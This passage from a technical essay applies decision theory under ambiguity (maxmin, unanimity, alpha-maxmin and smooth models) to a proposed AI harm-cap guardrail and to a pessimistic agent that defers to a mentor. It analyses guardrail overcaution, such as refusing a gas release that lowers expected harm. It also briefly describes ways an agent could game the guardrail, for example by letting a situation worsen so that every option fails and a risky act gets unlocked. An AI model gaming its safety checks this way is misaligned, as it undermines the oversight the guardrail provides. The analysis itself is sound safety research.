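Wald's argument also does not show that a lower worst case is worth what we give up to get it. His rule would still choose test A if test B were wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time for safe drugs and 10.1 per cent of the time for toxic ones.

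### Unanimity and caution

Instead of making promises about the truth, one can ask which choices a person can justify. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a unanimity rule, under which a person prefers one act to another only if every distribution in a credal set supports this. In symbols,

f ≿* g exactly when E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

The rule leaves many pairs of acts unranked. In the running example with κ = 0.04, it cannot rank the act against a known 0.10 chance of harm, because the act is safer than that under h₁ and h₂ but more dangerous under h₃.

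People still have to choose when the unanimity rule gives no answer. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) therefore uses two preference relations. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and the unanimity rule represents these choices. A choice is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. The subjective relation, written ≿ below, has to rank every pair of acts.

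Two axioms connect the relations:

- Consistency: if f ≿* g, then f ≿ g. A chooser cannot reasonably reject a preference that has a convincing argument behind it.
- Caution: if f is a constant act and g ≿* f does not hold, then f ≿ g. Unless every distribution supports the uncertain act, the chooser goes with the constant one.

We can see how the axioms lead to the worst case by comparing the act in the running example with a constant act that has a known chance r of harm. If r is 0.50 or more, the example act is at least as safe as the constant act under all three hypotheses, so by consistency the chooser finds it at least as good. If r is below 0.50, the example act is more dangerous under h₃, so by caution the chooser finds the constant act at least as good. The example act must therefore be exactly as good as a known chance of harm equal to its harm bound, 0.50.

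The same argument works for any act and any utilities. An act's value is the point at which unanimity fails, which is its lowest expected utility over the set. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the subjective relation then follows the maxmin rule with the same credal set as the unanimity rule. They no longer need to assume uncertainty aversion, because it follows from caution. With a stronger version of caution, in which the chooser strictly prefers the constant act, they can also drop certainty independence and monotonicity for the subjective relation, which then only has to be complete, transitive and continuous.

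This gives the set a clearer meaning than it had in Gilboa and Schmeidler's original theorem, where it comes only from the chooser's preferences. Here it also determines which preferences the chooser can justify to others. But the argument relies mostly on caution, which is much harder to accept than consistency. With κ = 0.04, caution makes a chooser prefer a known 0.49 chance of harm to the act in the running example, even though the act's posterior average is 0.042. This is solely because the act's chance of harm is slightly above 0.49 under h₃, which has a weight of 0.05.

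Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that caution is a demanding and rather extreme assumption. Without it, the subjective relation can use any closed and convex subset of the original credal set. If that subset contains a single distribution, the chooser maximises expected utility. Someone who averages the hypotheses in the plausible set therefore also satisfies consistency, because an option that is at least as good as another under every hypothesis is also at least as good on average. The demand for justifiable choices supports following the models when they all agree, but choosing the worst case when they disagree also requires a commitment to caution.

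### Giving up completeness or transitivity

Under standard continuity and monotonicity conditions, complete and transitive preferences that satisfy full independence must come from a single distribution. Anyone who uses several distributions therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. Maxmin preferences violate full independence, while preferences under Bewley's rule satisfy it but are incomplete.

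Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study rules that satisfy independence but may violate completeness, transitivity or both. One of them, which Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper proposed in 2011, ranks an act at least as good as another if at least one distribution supports this, whereas unanimity requires every distribution to support it. Such preferences are complete but can form cycles. In the running example with κ = 0.1, the act has a harm probability of 0.01 under h₁ and 0.04 under h₂. The act is at least as good as a known 0.02 chance of harm because it is safer under h₁. A known 0.03 chance of harm is at least as good as the act because the act is more dangerous under h₂. An agent that needed only one supporting hypothesis at each step could therefore swap a known 0.02 risk for the act, and then the act for a known 0.03 risk.

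A guardrail that approves an act when any plausible hypothesis supports it would be open to this kind of manipulation. Nakamura and Yanagita state a weaker form of transitivity that rules it out. If a constant act x is at least as good as f, and f is at least as good as a constant act y, then x must be at least as good as y. They apply this condition to a family of rules in which a person has several sets of distributions and accepts a comparison if all the distributions in at least one set support it. These rules satisfy the condition exactly when every two sets share at least one distribution.

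Complete preferences in this family must give equal weight to two procedures. One is to look for a panel that unanimously supports the comparison, and the other is to check that every panel has at least one distribution supporting it. With only two states, these preferences reduce to ordinary expected utility. So even the weaker transitivity, combined with completeness and independence, leaves little room for ambiguity in simple cases.

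None of these rules requires the most pessimistic model to decide. A guardrail could follow Bewley and leave a case undecided when the models disagree, but it would still need a default until the case is settled.

### When refusing is dangerous

In Bewley's terms, an act passes the cap if, under every hypothesis in the plausible set, it is at least as safe as a known chance c of harm. If it fails under some hypothesis, the caution axiom supports taking the known risk instead. But the guardrail cannot take that risk; it refuses the act, and the axiom supports refusing only if refusing is itself a constant act.

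Refusing is safe in the slot-machine simulation because the episode ends without an explosion. Elsewhere, the effects of refusing may also depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a gauge in a chemical plant shows dangerously high pressure, and an AI system proposes to release some gas. Either the gauge is faulty, in which case the release may hurt people for no reason, or the pressure really is too high, in which case the tank may burst if the gas isn't released. Both hypotheses are in the plausible set, and c = 0.05.

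| Hypothesis | Weight | Harm probability if the system releases gas | Harm probability if it does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty gauge | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| High pressure | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Posterior average | | 0.073 | 0.127 |
| Harm bound | | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A guardrail that checks only the proposed act blocks the gas release, leaving the plant with an option whose harm bound is four times as high. If the guardrail checks both options, both fail. Randomising between them does not help enough, since even the best mixture, which releases the gas with probability 0.81, has a harm bound of 0.083.

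The unanimity rule cannot rank the two options, because each is safer under one of the hypotheses. Caution does not apply directly, because neither option is constant. A chooser who accepts the rest of the theorem by Gilboa and colleagues can still compare each option with known risks, and will release the gas because 0.10 is lower than 0.40. Releasing it is also better on the posterior averages. The cap blocks an act that both maxmin expected utility and ordinary expected utility recommend.

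Designers could instead measure how much an act raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If they require the rise to be at most 0.05 under every hypothesis, the guardrail still blocks releasing the gas, because that adds 0.09 if the gauge is faulty. If they compare posterior averages, as LawZero's 2026 guardrail does when it decides whether to release an answer, the guardrail allows releasing the gas, because that lowers the average probability of harm by 0.054.

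Alternatively, the agent could apply the cap only when at least one option passes it, and otherwise choose the option with the lowest harm bound. This gives the right answer in the plant. But an agent might gain permission for a risky act by first letting the situation get so bad that every option fails.

### Deferring to a mentor

A system that can hand over a difficult decision does not depend on refusal being harmless. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could limit their own guardrail's overcaution.

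The agent takes the most probable models of the world until their combined posterior weight exceeds a fraction β. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is a maxmin rule applied to reward, without a separate cap on harm.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would get. If that reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

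Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause any given event that has never happened before. For any such event E, there is a model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so data collected before then cannot change their relative weights. As long as the pessimistic model remains among those the agent consults, any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent will choose another plan or defer to the mentor.

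The probability of avoiding E in this way is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the model that predicts disaster after E. If w is 0.001, β must be at least 0.99995 for this bound to reach 95 per cent.

This is a stronger argument for pessimism than one based on the caution axiom, because it explains what the pessimistic model contributes. Nobody has to define harm or foresee the particular disaster. The agent's models only have to include one that predicts zero reward after E, which they do if E is simple enough for a computer to recognise within set limits of time and memory. But the argument applies equally to good events, so a very pessimistic agent is also unlikely to try a useful new treatment before the mentor does.

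Cohen and Hutter show that, despite its pessimism, the agent's own policy eventually earns an expected reward at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls towards 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

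Like the guardrail's guarantee, these results require the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers. The results about reward and deferring also require a correct model of the mentor. They describe what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. The safety result does not cover events the mentor causes, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe.

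Deferring to a mentor is not a constant act either, because the mentor's action may turn out well under one hypothesis and badly under another. The reason to defer is trust in the mentor's judgement, not the caution axiom. In the chemical plant, deferring helps if an operator can check the gauge before the tank bursts. If nobody can respond in time, deferring has the same result as doing nothing, and the harm bound is 0.40.

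## Where does the set of plausible models come from?

The arguments for letting the most pessimistic model decide all assume that someone has already chosen a set of models. In the running example, adding h₃ to that set raises the harm bound from 0.04 to 0.50. Decision theorists have obtained such sets from a person's choices, from the limits of that person's evidence, from outside information, and from tests that eliminate models from a larger family. The guardrail's plausible set comes from a test, and a harm bound would mean something different if the set came from one of the other sources.

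### Choices

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the credal set is whatever set fits a person's preferences. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, point out that the theorem gives no grounds for interpreting this set as the person's information. The model does not include that information, although it is the motivation for the model.

As a result, the size of the set depends on both what people believe and how cautious they are. Suppose Ana knows that between 40% and 60% of the balls in an urn are red, and she judges every bet by its worst case. Ben knows only that between 30% and 70% are red, but he is less cautious and values each bet halfway between its worst case and its value if half the balls are red. Ana values a bet on red at 0.4. Ben values it at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.4. They agree about every other bet on the urn too,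 so the theorem assigns both of them the range from 40% to 60%, although Ben has not ruled out 35%.

Suppose designers inferred the set of plausible models from a regulator's choices, and she considered some act as bad as a known 0.2 chance of harm. The harm bound would then be 0.2. That number would help a guardrail act as she would, but it would not bound the true probability of harm, because she might consider 0.3 possible and give it less weight in her choices.

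### Imprecise belief

A credal set can instead describe a person's beliefs directly, regardless of what they choose. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) that people should sometimes suspend judgement between probability distributions, just as they suspend judgement between theories. He represented their beliefs by a convex set of all the distributions they have not ruled out.

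The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. Suppose a credal set contains P₁, P₂ and all their mixtures.

| | Minor injury | Serious injury | Either injury | No injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P₁ | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| P₂ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Lower probability | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
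| Upper probability | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The harm bound is the upper probability of harm, which is its highest probability under any distribution in the plausible set. For an injury, this equals 1 minus the lower probability of no injury. The upper probabilities of different injuries need not add up to the upper probability that at least one occurs. For example, if two kinds of injury have upper probabilities of 0.08 and 0.05, the upper probability of either can be 0.10 rather than 0.13, because no single distribution is the worst for both. Designers who calculated a separate bound for each kind of harm and added the results could therefore refuse acts that a single bound would allow.

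In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley explained these numbers as betting prices. A person's lower probability is the most they would pay for a ticket worth €1 if the event happens, and their upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. With the set above, a person would buy a ticket on a serious injury for up to €0.02 and sell one for €0.05 or more. At prices in between they would do neither, whereas a person with a single probability would always be willing to do one or the other.

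The case for imprecise belief is strongest when there is little evidence. James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), considers a coin that might have any bias at all. Treating every bias as equally likely, a common Bayesian response, commits the believer to a probability of exactly 17/101 for fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, slightly more than the chance of rolling a six. Joyce doubts that a person who knows nothing about the coin has evidence for such a specific opinion. A set of distributions avoids this commitment and can represent the difference between this coin and one tossed thousands of times.

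Someone with no evidence at all may have to give harm a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, and a guardrail that uses this range refuses everything. Walley later proposed a model in which the range narrows as evidence arrives. If an act has caused harm in k of n trials, the probability of harm next time ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s), where a larger s makes the range narrow more slowly. An act needs 38 harmless trials before its upper probability falls to 0.05 if s = 2, and 19 if s = 1. The evidence doesn't determine s, so designers still have to decide how wide the set should be. They also need a source of trials other than the agent, because the guardrail refuses the act until enough trials have been run.

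### Information from outside

Gajdos and colleagues model information and caution separately. Their chooser knows that the true distribution lies in an objective set P and ranks pairs of information sets and acts. The chooser can therefore compare the same bet under different information, such as a bet on drawing black from an urn whose contents are known and from one whose contents are unknown.

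Their axioms resemble Gilboa and Schmeidler's, with two additions. When P contains a single distribution, the chooser must treat its probabilities as known odds. And if one act is at least as good as another under each distribution in P, it must be at least as good when the chooser knows only that the true distribution is in P. The chooser then applies the maxmin rule to a selected set inside P. The chooser is as pessimistic as the information allows if that set is all of P, and maximises expected utility if it contains only one distribution.

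Gajdos and colleagues add an axiom about how people treat randomised acts, and prove that one person selects a larger set than another exactly when that person is more averse to imprecise information. This holds even if the two have different attitudes to risk. Ana and Ben's choices looked the same, but they differ in both their information and their aversion to imprecision. Ana's information is more precise, and she uses all of her set, while Ben uses the middle half of his.

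Under further axioms, the selected set is a copy of P shrunk towards a central point, called the Steiner point. A number ε between 0 and 1 gives the size of the copy, and the value of an act is

ε × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre).

Suppose a guardrail's designers know only that an act's probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.50. With ε = 1 the harm bound is 0.50, with ε = 0.5 it is about 0.38, and with ε = 0 it is 0.255, the centre of the range. Even the least cautious bound is far above the running example's posterior average of 0.042, because the centre depends only on the shape of P and not on how plausible its members are.

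The centre also depends on how designers describe the possibilities. If they know nothing and distinguish only harm from no harm, the centre gives harm a probability of 1/2, but if they list one harmful outcome and three harmless ones, it gives harm a probability of 1/4. With ε = 1 the description makes no difference, since the worst case is certain harm either way.

This approach suits a division of labour in which scientists supply P and a regulator chooses ε, but Gajdos and colleagues do not explain how anyone obtains P. The approach works for an urn whose contents an experimenter has partly disclosed, but nobody can provide a similar assurance about the world in which a guardrail operates. Even if P contains the truth, the highest probability of harm over a smaller selected set may be too low.

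### Reliability tests

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, begin with all the distributions a person considers possible and grade them by reliability, which depends on the information behind them. In their example, a bettor knows both players in one tennis match well and expects an even contest, but knows nothing about either player in another match. She might give each player an even chance in both matches, but in the second match many other probabilities are as reliable as one half.

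The person discards every distribution whose reliability is below a threshold and applies the maxmin rule to the rest. A higher threshold leaves a smaller set and so increases epistemic risk, the risk of having discarded the correct distribution. If only an even chance is reliable enough in the first match, a bet on either player is worth 0.5, while either bet is worth 0 in the second match if every probability is reliable enough there.

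In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) use the observed data to select the plausible theories. Each theory combines a prior over some unknown feature of the world with an account of how each observation arose. The chooser keeps a theory if the probability it assigned to the data is at least a fixed fraction of the probability assigned by the best theory, which is a likelihood-ratio test. When each theory is a single value of an unknown number, a fraction of about 0.15 matches the usual 95 per cent test in large samples. The chooser repeats the test after every observation, so a discarded theory can return.

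The set can therefore grow as well as shrink. In one of their examples, an agent draws balls from a series of urns with five balls each. A single coin toss fixes the colour of one ball in every urn. A different administrator chooses the other four for each urn, with at least one black and one white. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with a test fraction of 0.1 puts the probability that the coin's ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. With a fraction of 0.001, the range widens between the fifth and the twentieth draw, even though the share of black balls drawn stays the same, because more draws leave room for more accounts of what the administrators did. A harm bound based on such a test could rise even if nothing alarming had happened.

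The test can also make a maxmin chooser too bold, as Heyen (2014) showed. Suppose there are two urns, and in each either a quarter or three quarters of the balls are black. A fair coin decided the contents of the first urn, and nobody knows how the second was filled. Someone draws a black ball from each and puts it back. The chance that the next ball from the first urn is black is now 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. For the second urn, the black draw was a third as likely under the one-quarter theory as under the three-quarters theory. A test fraction of 0.5 therefore rules out the one-quarter theory, and the lowest remaining chance of black is 0.75. A maxmin chooser betting on black now prefers the second urn, even though it is the ambiguous one. The guardrail's harm bound can fall below the posterior average for the same reason.

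Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they have no axiomatic foundation for this way of learning, but defend it as psychologically plausible. Their model implies that ambiguity about a single fixed urn eventually disappears. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, under which some ambiguity can remain no matter how much data arrives.

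Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, think it unreasonable to treat every distribution that passes as equally trustworthy. They give each distribution p a confidence level φ(p) between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. Their chooser discards those below a threshold and values an act at the lowest remaining

E_p[u(f)] / φ(p),

where the worst possible outcome has a utility of 0. Dividing by a low confidence raises the result, so a distrusted distribution is less likely to be the minimum. Suppose confidence in a share r of red balls is 4r(1 − r), and the threshold is 0.75. The shares from 25% to 75% pass. A bet on red is worth 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, compared with 0.25 under the maxmin rule for the same range.

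Their theorem requires independence only when people mix acts with the worst outcome, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's requires it more broadly. It also limits how mixing with other constant acts can change a ranking. The theorem again shows how little we can learn about people's beliefs from their choices. A maxmin chooser with the range from 40% to 60% makes the same choices as someone who has a confidence of 0.5 in a share of 20%, because 0.2/0.5 is also 0.4, the low end of that range.

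### Where the posterior cutoff fits

The plausible set also results from a test. Bengio and colleagues score hypotheses by posterior weight, and κ determines which ones the guardrail uses.

| Approach | What it grades | What passes | How the survivors count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gärdenfors and Sahlin | Reliability of the information behind a distribution | Anything above a threshold | Equally |
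| Epstein and Schneider | Probability a theory gave the data | Anything above a fraction of the best | Equally |
| Chateauneuf and Faro | Confidence in a distribution | Anything above a threshold | According to confidence |
| Bengio and colleagues | Prior weight × probability given to the data | Anything with at least κ of the running total | Equally |

Unlike Gärdenfors and Sahlin's threshold, κ allows designers to put a number on the epistemic risk. The chance that the guardrail ever discards the true hypothesis is at most about κ divided by that hypothesis's prior weight.

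The likelihood-ratio test does not account for how plausible a hypothesis was before the data. Suppose h₃ predicted the data five times as well as h₁ and h₂, but has a posterior weight of only 0.05 because its prior weight was about 0.01. A likelihood-ratio test with a fraction of 0.1 keeps all three hypotheses, so the harm bound is 0.50, whereas the guardrail with κ = 0.1 drops h₃.

Prior weights are useful when the list of hypotheses is long. Suppose it includes a fair coin and, for each of the 1,024 possible results of ten tosses, a hypothesis that predicts exactly that result. After ten tosses, one of these has predicted every toss correctly. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the data 1/1,024 as much probability, so it fails the likelihood-ratio test at any fraction above 0.001. But if it began with half the prior weight and the other hypotheses shared the rest equally, its posterior weight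 is still one half, and it stays in the plausible set for any κ up to 0.5.

But the cutoff also depends on how designers divide up the hypotheses. If they split h₁ into 20 versions with identical predictions, each has a weight of 0.035. At κ = 0.1, h₃ then ranks second and passes, so the harm bound rises from 0.04 to 0.50. If they instead split h₃ into two equal versions, each has a weight of 0.025 and fails at κ = 0.04, so the bound falls from 0.50 to 0.04. Neither change affects the posterior average or the likelihood-ratio test. Bengio and colleagues allow duplicate hypotheses, and their guarantee still holds, but splitting the true hypothesis lowers its prior weight, so the guarantee requires a lower κ.

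With graded confidence, h₃ would barely matter. Let the confidence in each hypothesis be its posterior weight divided by the leader's, so that h₃ has 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07. If avoiding harm has a utility of 1, dividing the act's expected utility by the confidence gives 0.99/1 under h₁ and 0.50/0.07, or about 7, under h₃. The minimum is therefore 0.99. A harm threshold of c = 0.05 corresponds to a value of 0.95, and h₃ would bring the minimum below that only if it gave the act a harm probability above 0.93.

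### Why not average?

The guardrail's weights also expose it to a Bayesian objection. They are posterior probabilities that add up to 1, so anyone who can calculate them precisely enough to apply the cutoff already has a single distribution, the posterior average, and can use it to maximise expected utility. The objection has less force against the other three tests. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability and Chateauneuf and Faro's confidence are not probabilities that a distribution is correct, and Epstein and Schneider's test needs no weights for rival theories.

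Ignoring the weights can make the guardrail refuse an act with less expected harm, under its own posterior, than one it accepts. At κ = 0.04, suppose one act has a harm probability of 0.20 under h₃ and 0 under h₁ and h₂, while another has 0.045 under all three. The guardrail refuses the first and accepts the second, although under the posterior a thousand acts like the first would cause about 10 harms and a thousand like the second about 45.

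One reply is that designers can trust the weights enough to exclude hypotheses below a cutoff, but not enough to average over hypotheses, because the cutoff tolerates larger errors in the prior. It assumes that the prior is wrong enough to spoil the average yet accurate enough to keep the true hypothesis above the cutoff.

Designers can also address that worry directly by assuming that each posterior weight might be too high or too low by a factor of up to 3. Tripling the weight of h₃, dividing the other two by 3 and rescaling gives the highest average consistent with this assumption, about 0.17. A guardrail could compare that number with c. It would still use a worst case, but over sets of weights instead of hypotheses, so h₃ would count for more than its stated weight without determining the result alone. The plausible set uses the weights to decide which hypotheses pass the cutoff and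 then ignores them, a sharp change that rough trust in the prior does not justify.

Another reply is that the guardrail is meant to provide a limit that is unlikely to be below the true probability of harm, rather than a best estimate of it. An engineer who expects a beam to hold 10 tonnes may certify it for 6 for the same reason, without ignoring her own estimate.

A Bayesian can also get a kind of coverage by adding hypotheses to the set, from the highest weight down, until their weights add up to 0.95. In the running example, this set contains h₁ and h₂ and gives a harm bound of 0.04. But the 95 per cent figure is only as reliable as the weights. Proposition 4.5 requires only that the true hypothesis have a prior weight above κ/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure.

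The requirement still excludes most hypotheses. Prior weights cannot add up to more than 1, so fewer than δ/κ hypotheses can meet it. With δ = 0.05 and κ = 0.0001, the promise covers fewer than 500 hypotheses. With κ = 0.04, it covers a hypothesis only if its prior weight is above 0.8, so it covers at most one. Designers who appeal to coverage therefore assume that the truth is among a limited number of hypotheses to which they gave enough prior weight at the start.

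Both replies also depend on the guardrail calculating the weights correctly. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the weights with machine learning, and they warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They list how to correct safely for a learned estimator's errors among the open problems.

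## Are there cautious rules that stop short of the worst case?

In the running example, the act's probability of harm is 0.042 under the posterior average and 0.50 under the most pessimistic hypothesis. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that give a number in between. The calculations below apply each rule to all three hypotheses, all of which are in the plausible set at κ = 0.04. Harm again has utility −1 and no harm has utility 0. A rule's harm estimate is the probability p for which the rule ranks the act equal to an option with a known probability p of harm.

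A rule that stops short of the worst case must sometimes go against a plausible hypothesis. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, proved this for acts with money prizes by showing that a maxmin preference is the least ambiguity-averse preference that ranks a sure payment above an uncertain act whenever at least one preference in the underlying set does. For example, a milder rule that puts an act's chance of harm at 0.35 ranks the act above a known 0.40 chance of harm, even though the known chance is safer under h₃.

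### Weighing the worst case against the best

In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz suggested that someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should judge an act by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. Ellsberg's bets defeat that rule, because they all have the same two payoffs. Alpha-maxmin applies the idea to expected utilities over a credal set instead:

value of f = α × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility of f).

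The pessimism weight α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and at α = 0 it judges every act by its best case. With α = 0.7, the harm estimate in the running example is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.353. A guardrail with c = 0.05 would accept the act only if α were below about 0.08. The calculation does not use the estimate of 0.04 under h₂, and it uses the posterior weights only to select the set.

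The rule can describe people who avoid ambiguity in some bets and seek it in others. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, the median non-neutral subject treated an unknown even chance of winning as a known chance of 0.43, and an unknown one-in-ten chance as 0.15. Suppose people give 70% weight to equal chances for all colours and 30% to an arbitrary distribution. (*α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Hartmann, 2021) describes earlier work on sets of distributions formed this way.) A colour's probability then lies between 0.35 and 0.65 in the two-colour bag, and between 0.07 and 0.37 in the ten-colour bag. With α = 0.73, the two bets are worth 0.43 and 0.15, as observed.

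The same numbers do not fit losses. They predict that people will treat an unknown even chance of losing as 0.57 and an unknown one-in-ten chance as 0.29, but the median answers were again 0.43 and 0.15. Fitting those answers would require an α of about 0.27. Designers who based α on people's bets on gains would therefore misjudge how the same people treat harm.

Alpha-maxmin also violates uncertainty aversion, even when α is well above one half. Suppose act f has harm probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.1 under h₁, h₂ and h₃, and act g has 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With α = 0.7, each has an estimate of 0.14. A fair coin toss between them has harm probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, so its estimate is 0.155. The toss leaves the worst case at 0.2 but raises the best case from 0 to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.15, the guardrail therefore accepts either act but rejects the coin toss, whereas the harm bound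 rejected both acts in its earlier example but accepted a toss between them.

### Why choices do not reveal the pessimism weight

Three people with very different beliefs can make the same choices.

| α | Possible share of red balls | Value of a bet on red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% to 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 30% to 70% | 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0% to 100% | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

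These three people also agree about every other bet on the urn. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that an observer cannot identify α and the set separately. Hartmann showed that the values of α that fit a given preference form a closed interval. Unless that interval is the single point one half, the α closest to one half goes with the largest set, and that set contains a distribution that gives some possible event a probability of 0. In the urn example, the largest set belongs to the person with α = 0.6, who rules out nothing.

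For a guardrail, the plausibility cutoff fixes the set of hypotheses in advance, so designers can choose α. But they can't infer α from a regulator's past decisions unless they also know which hypotheses she was considering.

In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002; journal version 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to identify the credal set first. They keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion. They define a person's preference for f over g as unambiguous if it survives mixing both acts with any third act, in any proportion, so that the person sees no way for hedging to change the comparison. This relation is a unanimity rule over a credal set, which they take as the ambiguity the person perceives.

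Each act then has a pessimism weight between 0 and 1. The weights of two acts can differ unless ranking the distributions in the set by expected utility gives the same order for both acts. A further axiom makes the weight the same for all acts, which gives alpha-maxmin.

That axiom is far more restrictive than it looks. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The [alpha]-MEU model*, proved that with finitely many states, a preference can satisfy all the axioms only if α is 0 or 1. In the urn example, the person with α = 0.75 and a range of 30% to 70% chooses exactly like a maxmin chooser with a range of 40% to 60%. Unambiguous preference depends only on choices, so it gives both people the range of 40% to 60%, and relative to that range the pessimism weight is 1. Eichberger and colleagues also gave an example with infinitely many states in which a preference satisfies the axioms.

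### Later foundations for alpha-maxmin

Hartmann avoids the problem by fixing α in advance, at any value except one half, and finding the axioms that go with it. His axioms concern complementary acts, which hedge each other perfectly, such as a bet on red and a bet on black. One axiom strengthens monotonicity. If f is at least as good as g in every state, then f must be better than g by enough to outweigh how much worse f's complement is than g's, with α and 1 − α as the weights. The other weakens uncertainty aversion, so that people may dislike mixing two acts provided they like mixing the complements enough to make up for it.

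The proof reconstructs a maxmin chooser from the alpha-maxmin one. If f′ is the mirror image of f, with every utility reversed, then

lowest expected utility of f = [α × value of f + (1 − α) × value of f′] / (2α − 1).

In the running example with α = 0.7, the act is worth −0.353. Its mirror image, which turns each harm into an equal benefit, is worth 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.157. From these two values, the formula recovers the worst case, (−0.247 + 0.047)/0.4 = −0.50. The formula would divide by zero at α = 1/2, a case Hartmann leaves open. For any other fixed α, the credal set is unique, but his theorem does not determine which α a person has.

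Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry*, use extra information to find the set. They consider an endless series of similar trials, such as draws from an urn with replacement. A person can then bet on the long-run share of red balls as well as on the next draw. Bets on the long-run share reveal which shares matter to the person, and ordinary bets can then reveal how pessimistic the person is about them. The series has infinitely many possible results, so the finite-state theorem does not apply. A guardrail can use this method only where an act is one of many similar ones, not for a disaster that can happen only once.

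Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, start with an incomplete preference that ranks f above g only if f is better in both the worst case and the best case. Bewley's unanimity rule cannot rank the act in the running example against one whose harm probabilities are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60, because the second act is safer under h₂. Bardier and colleagues' chooser prefers the first act because its maximum and minimum harm probabilities are both lower.

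If the two cases conflict, the chooser needs a further rule. Bardier and colleagues prove that any completion satisfying the axioms Ghirardato and colleagues used is an alpha-maxmin preference. The weight α is the same for every act and is unique if the original preference was incomplete. The incomplete preference fixes the sets, so the remaining choices reveal α. The best and worst cases may also come from different sets, a version that *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) represents as a game between two selves.

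### Averaging with a penalty for disagreement

Alpha-maxmin makes no use of the fact that h₃ has a weight of 0.05 and h₁ a weight of 0.70. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, published in 2005, keep the weights. Their rule calculates the act's expected utility Uᵢ under each hypothesis, transforms it by an increasing function φ, and then averages:

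value of f = w₁ · φ(U₁) + w₂ · φ(U₂) + w₃ · φ(U₃).

If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks acts by the posterior average. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, a loss under one hypothesis counts for more than an equally large gain under another. A concave function also describes risk aversion about money, where losing €100 hurts more than winning €100 helps.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three assumptions:

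- People follow expected utility for lotteries with known odds.
- They also follow expected utility for bets on which hypothesis is right, though they may be more cautious about these bets than about lotteries.
- They treat an ordinary act as such a bet. For each hypothesis, it pays the sure amount that would be as good as the act if that hypothesis were right.

The function φ measures the extra caution in the second assumption. For example, someone may think a certain expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed, but trust that figure less than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery.

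For constant ambiguity aversion, φ has an exponential form, φ(x) = −e^(−θx)/θ, where θ is the strength of the aversion. The harm estimate is then

ln(0.70 · e^(0.01θ) + 0.25 · e^(0.04θ) + 0.05 · e^(0.50θ)) / θ.

| Strength θ | Harm estimate | Guardrail with c = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0.042 | Accepts |
| 1 | 0.048 | Accepts |
| 2 | 0.057 | Refuses |
| 10 | 0.215 | Refuses |
| 100 | 0.470 | Refuses |
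| No limit | 0.50 | Refuses |

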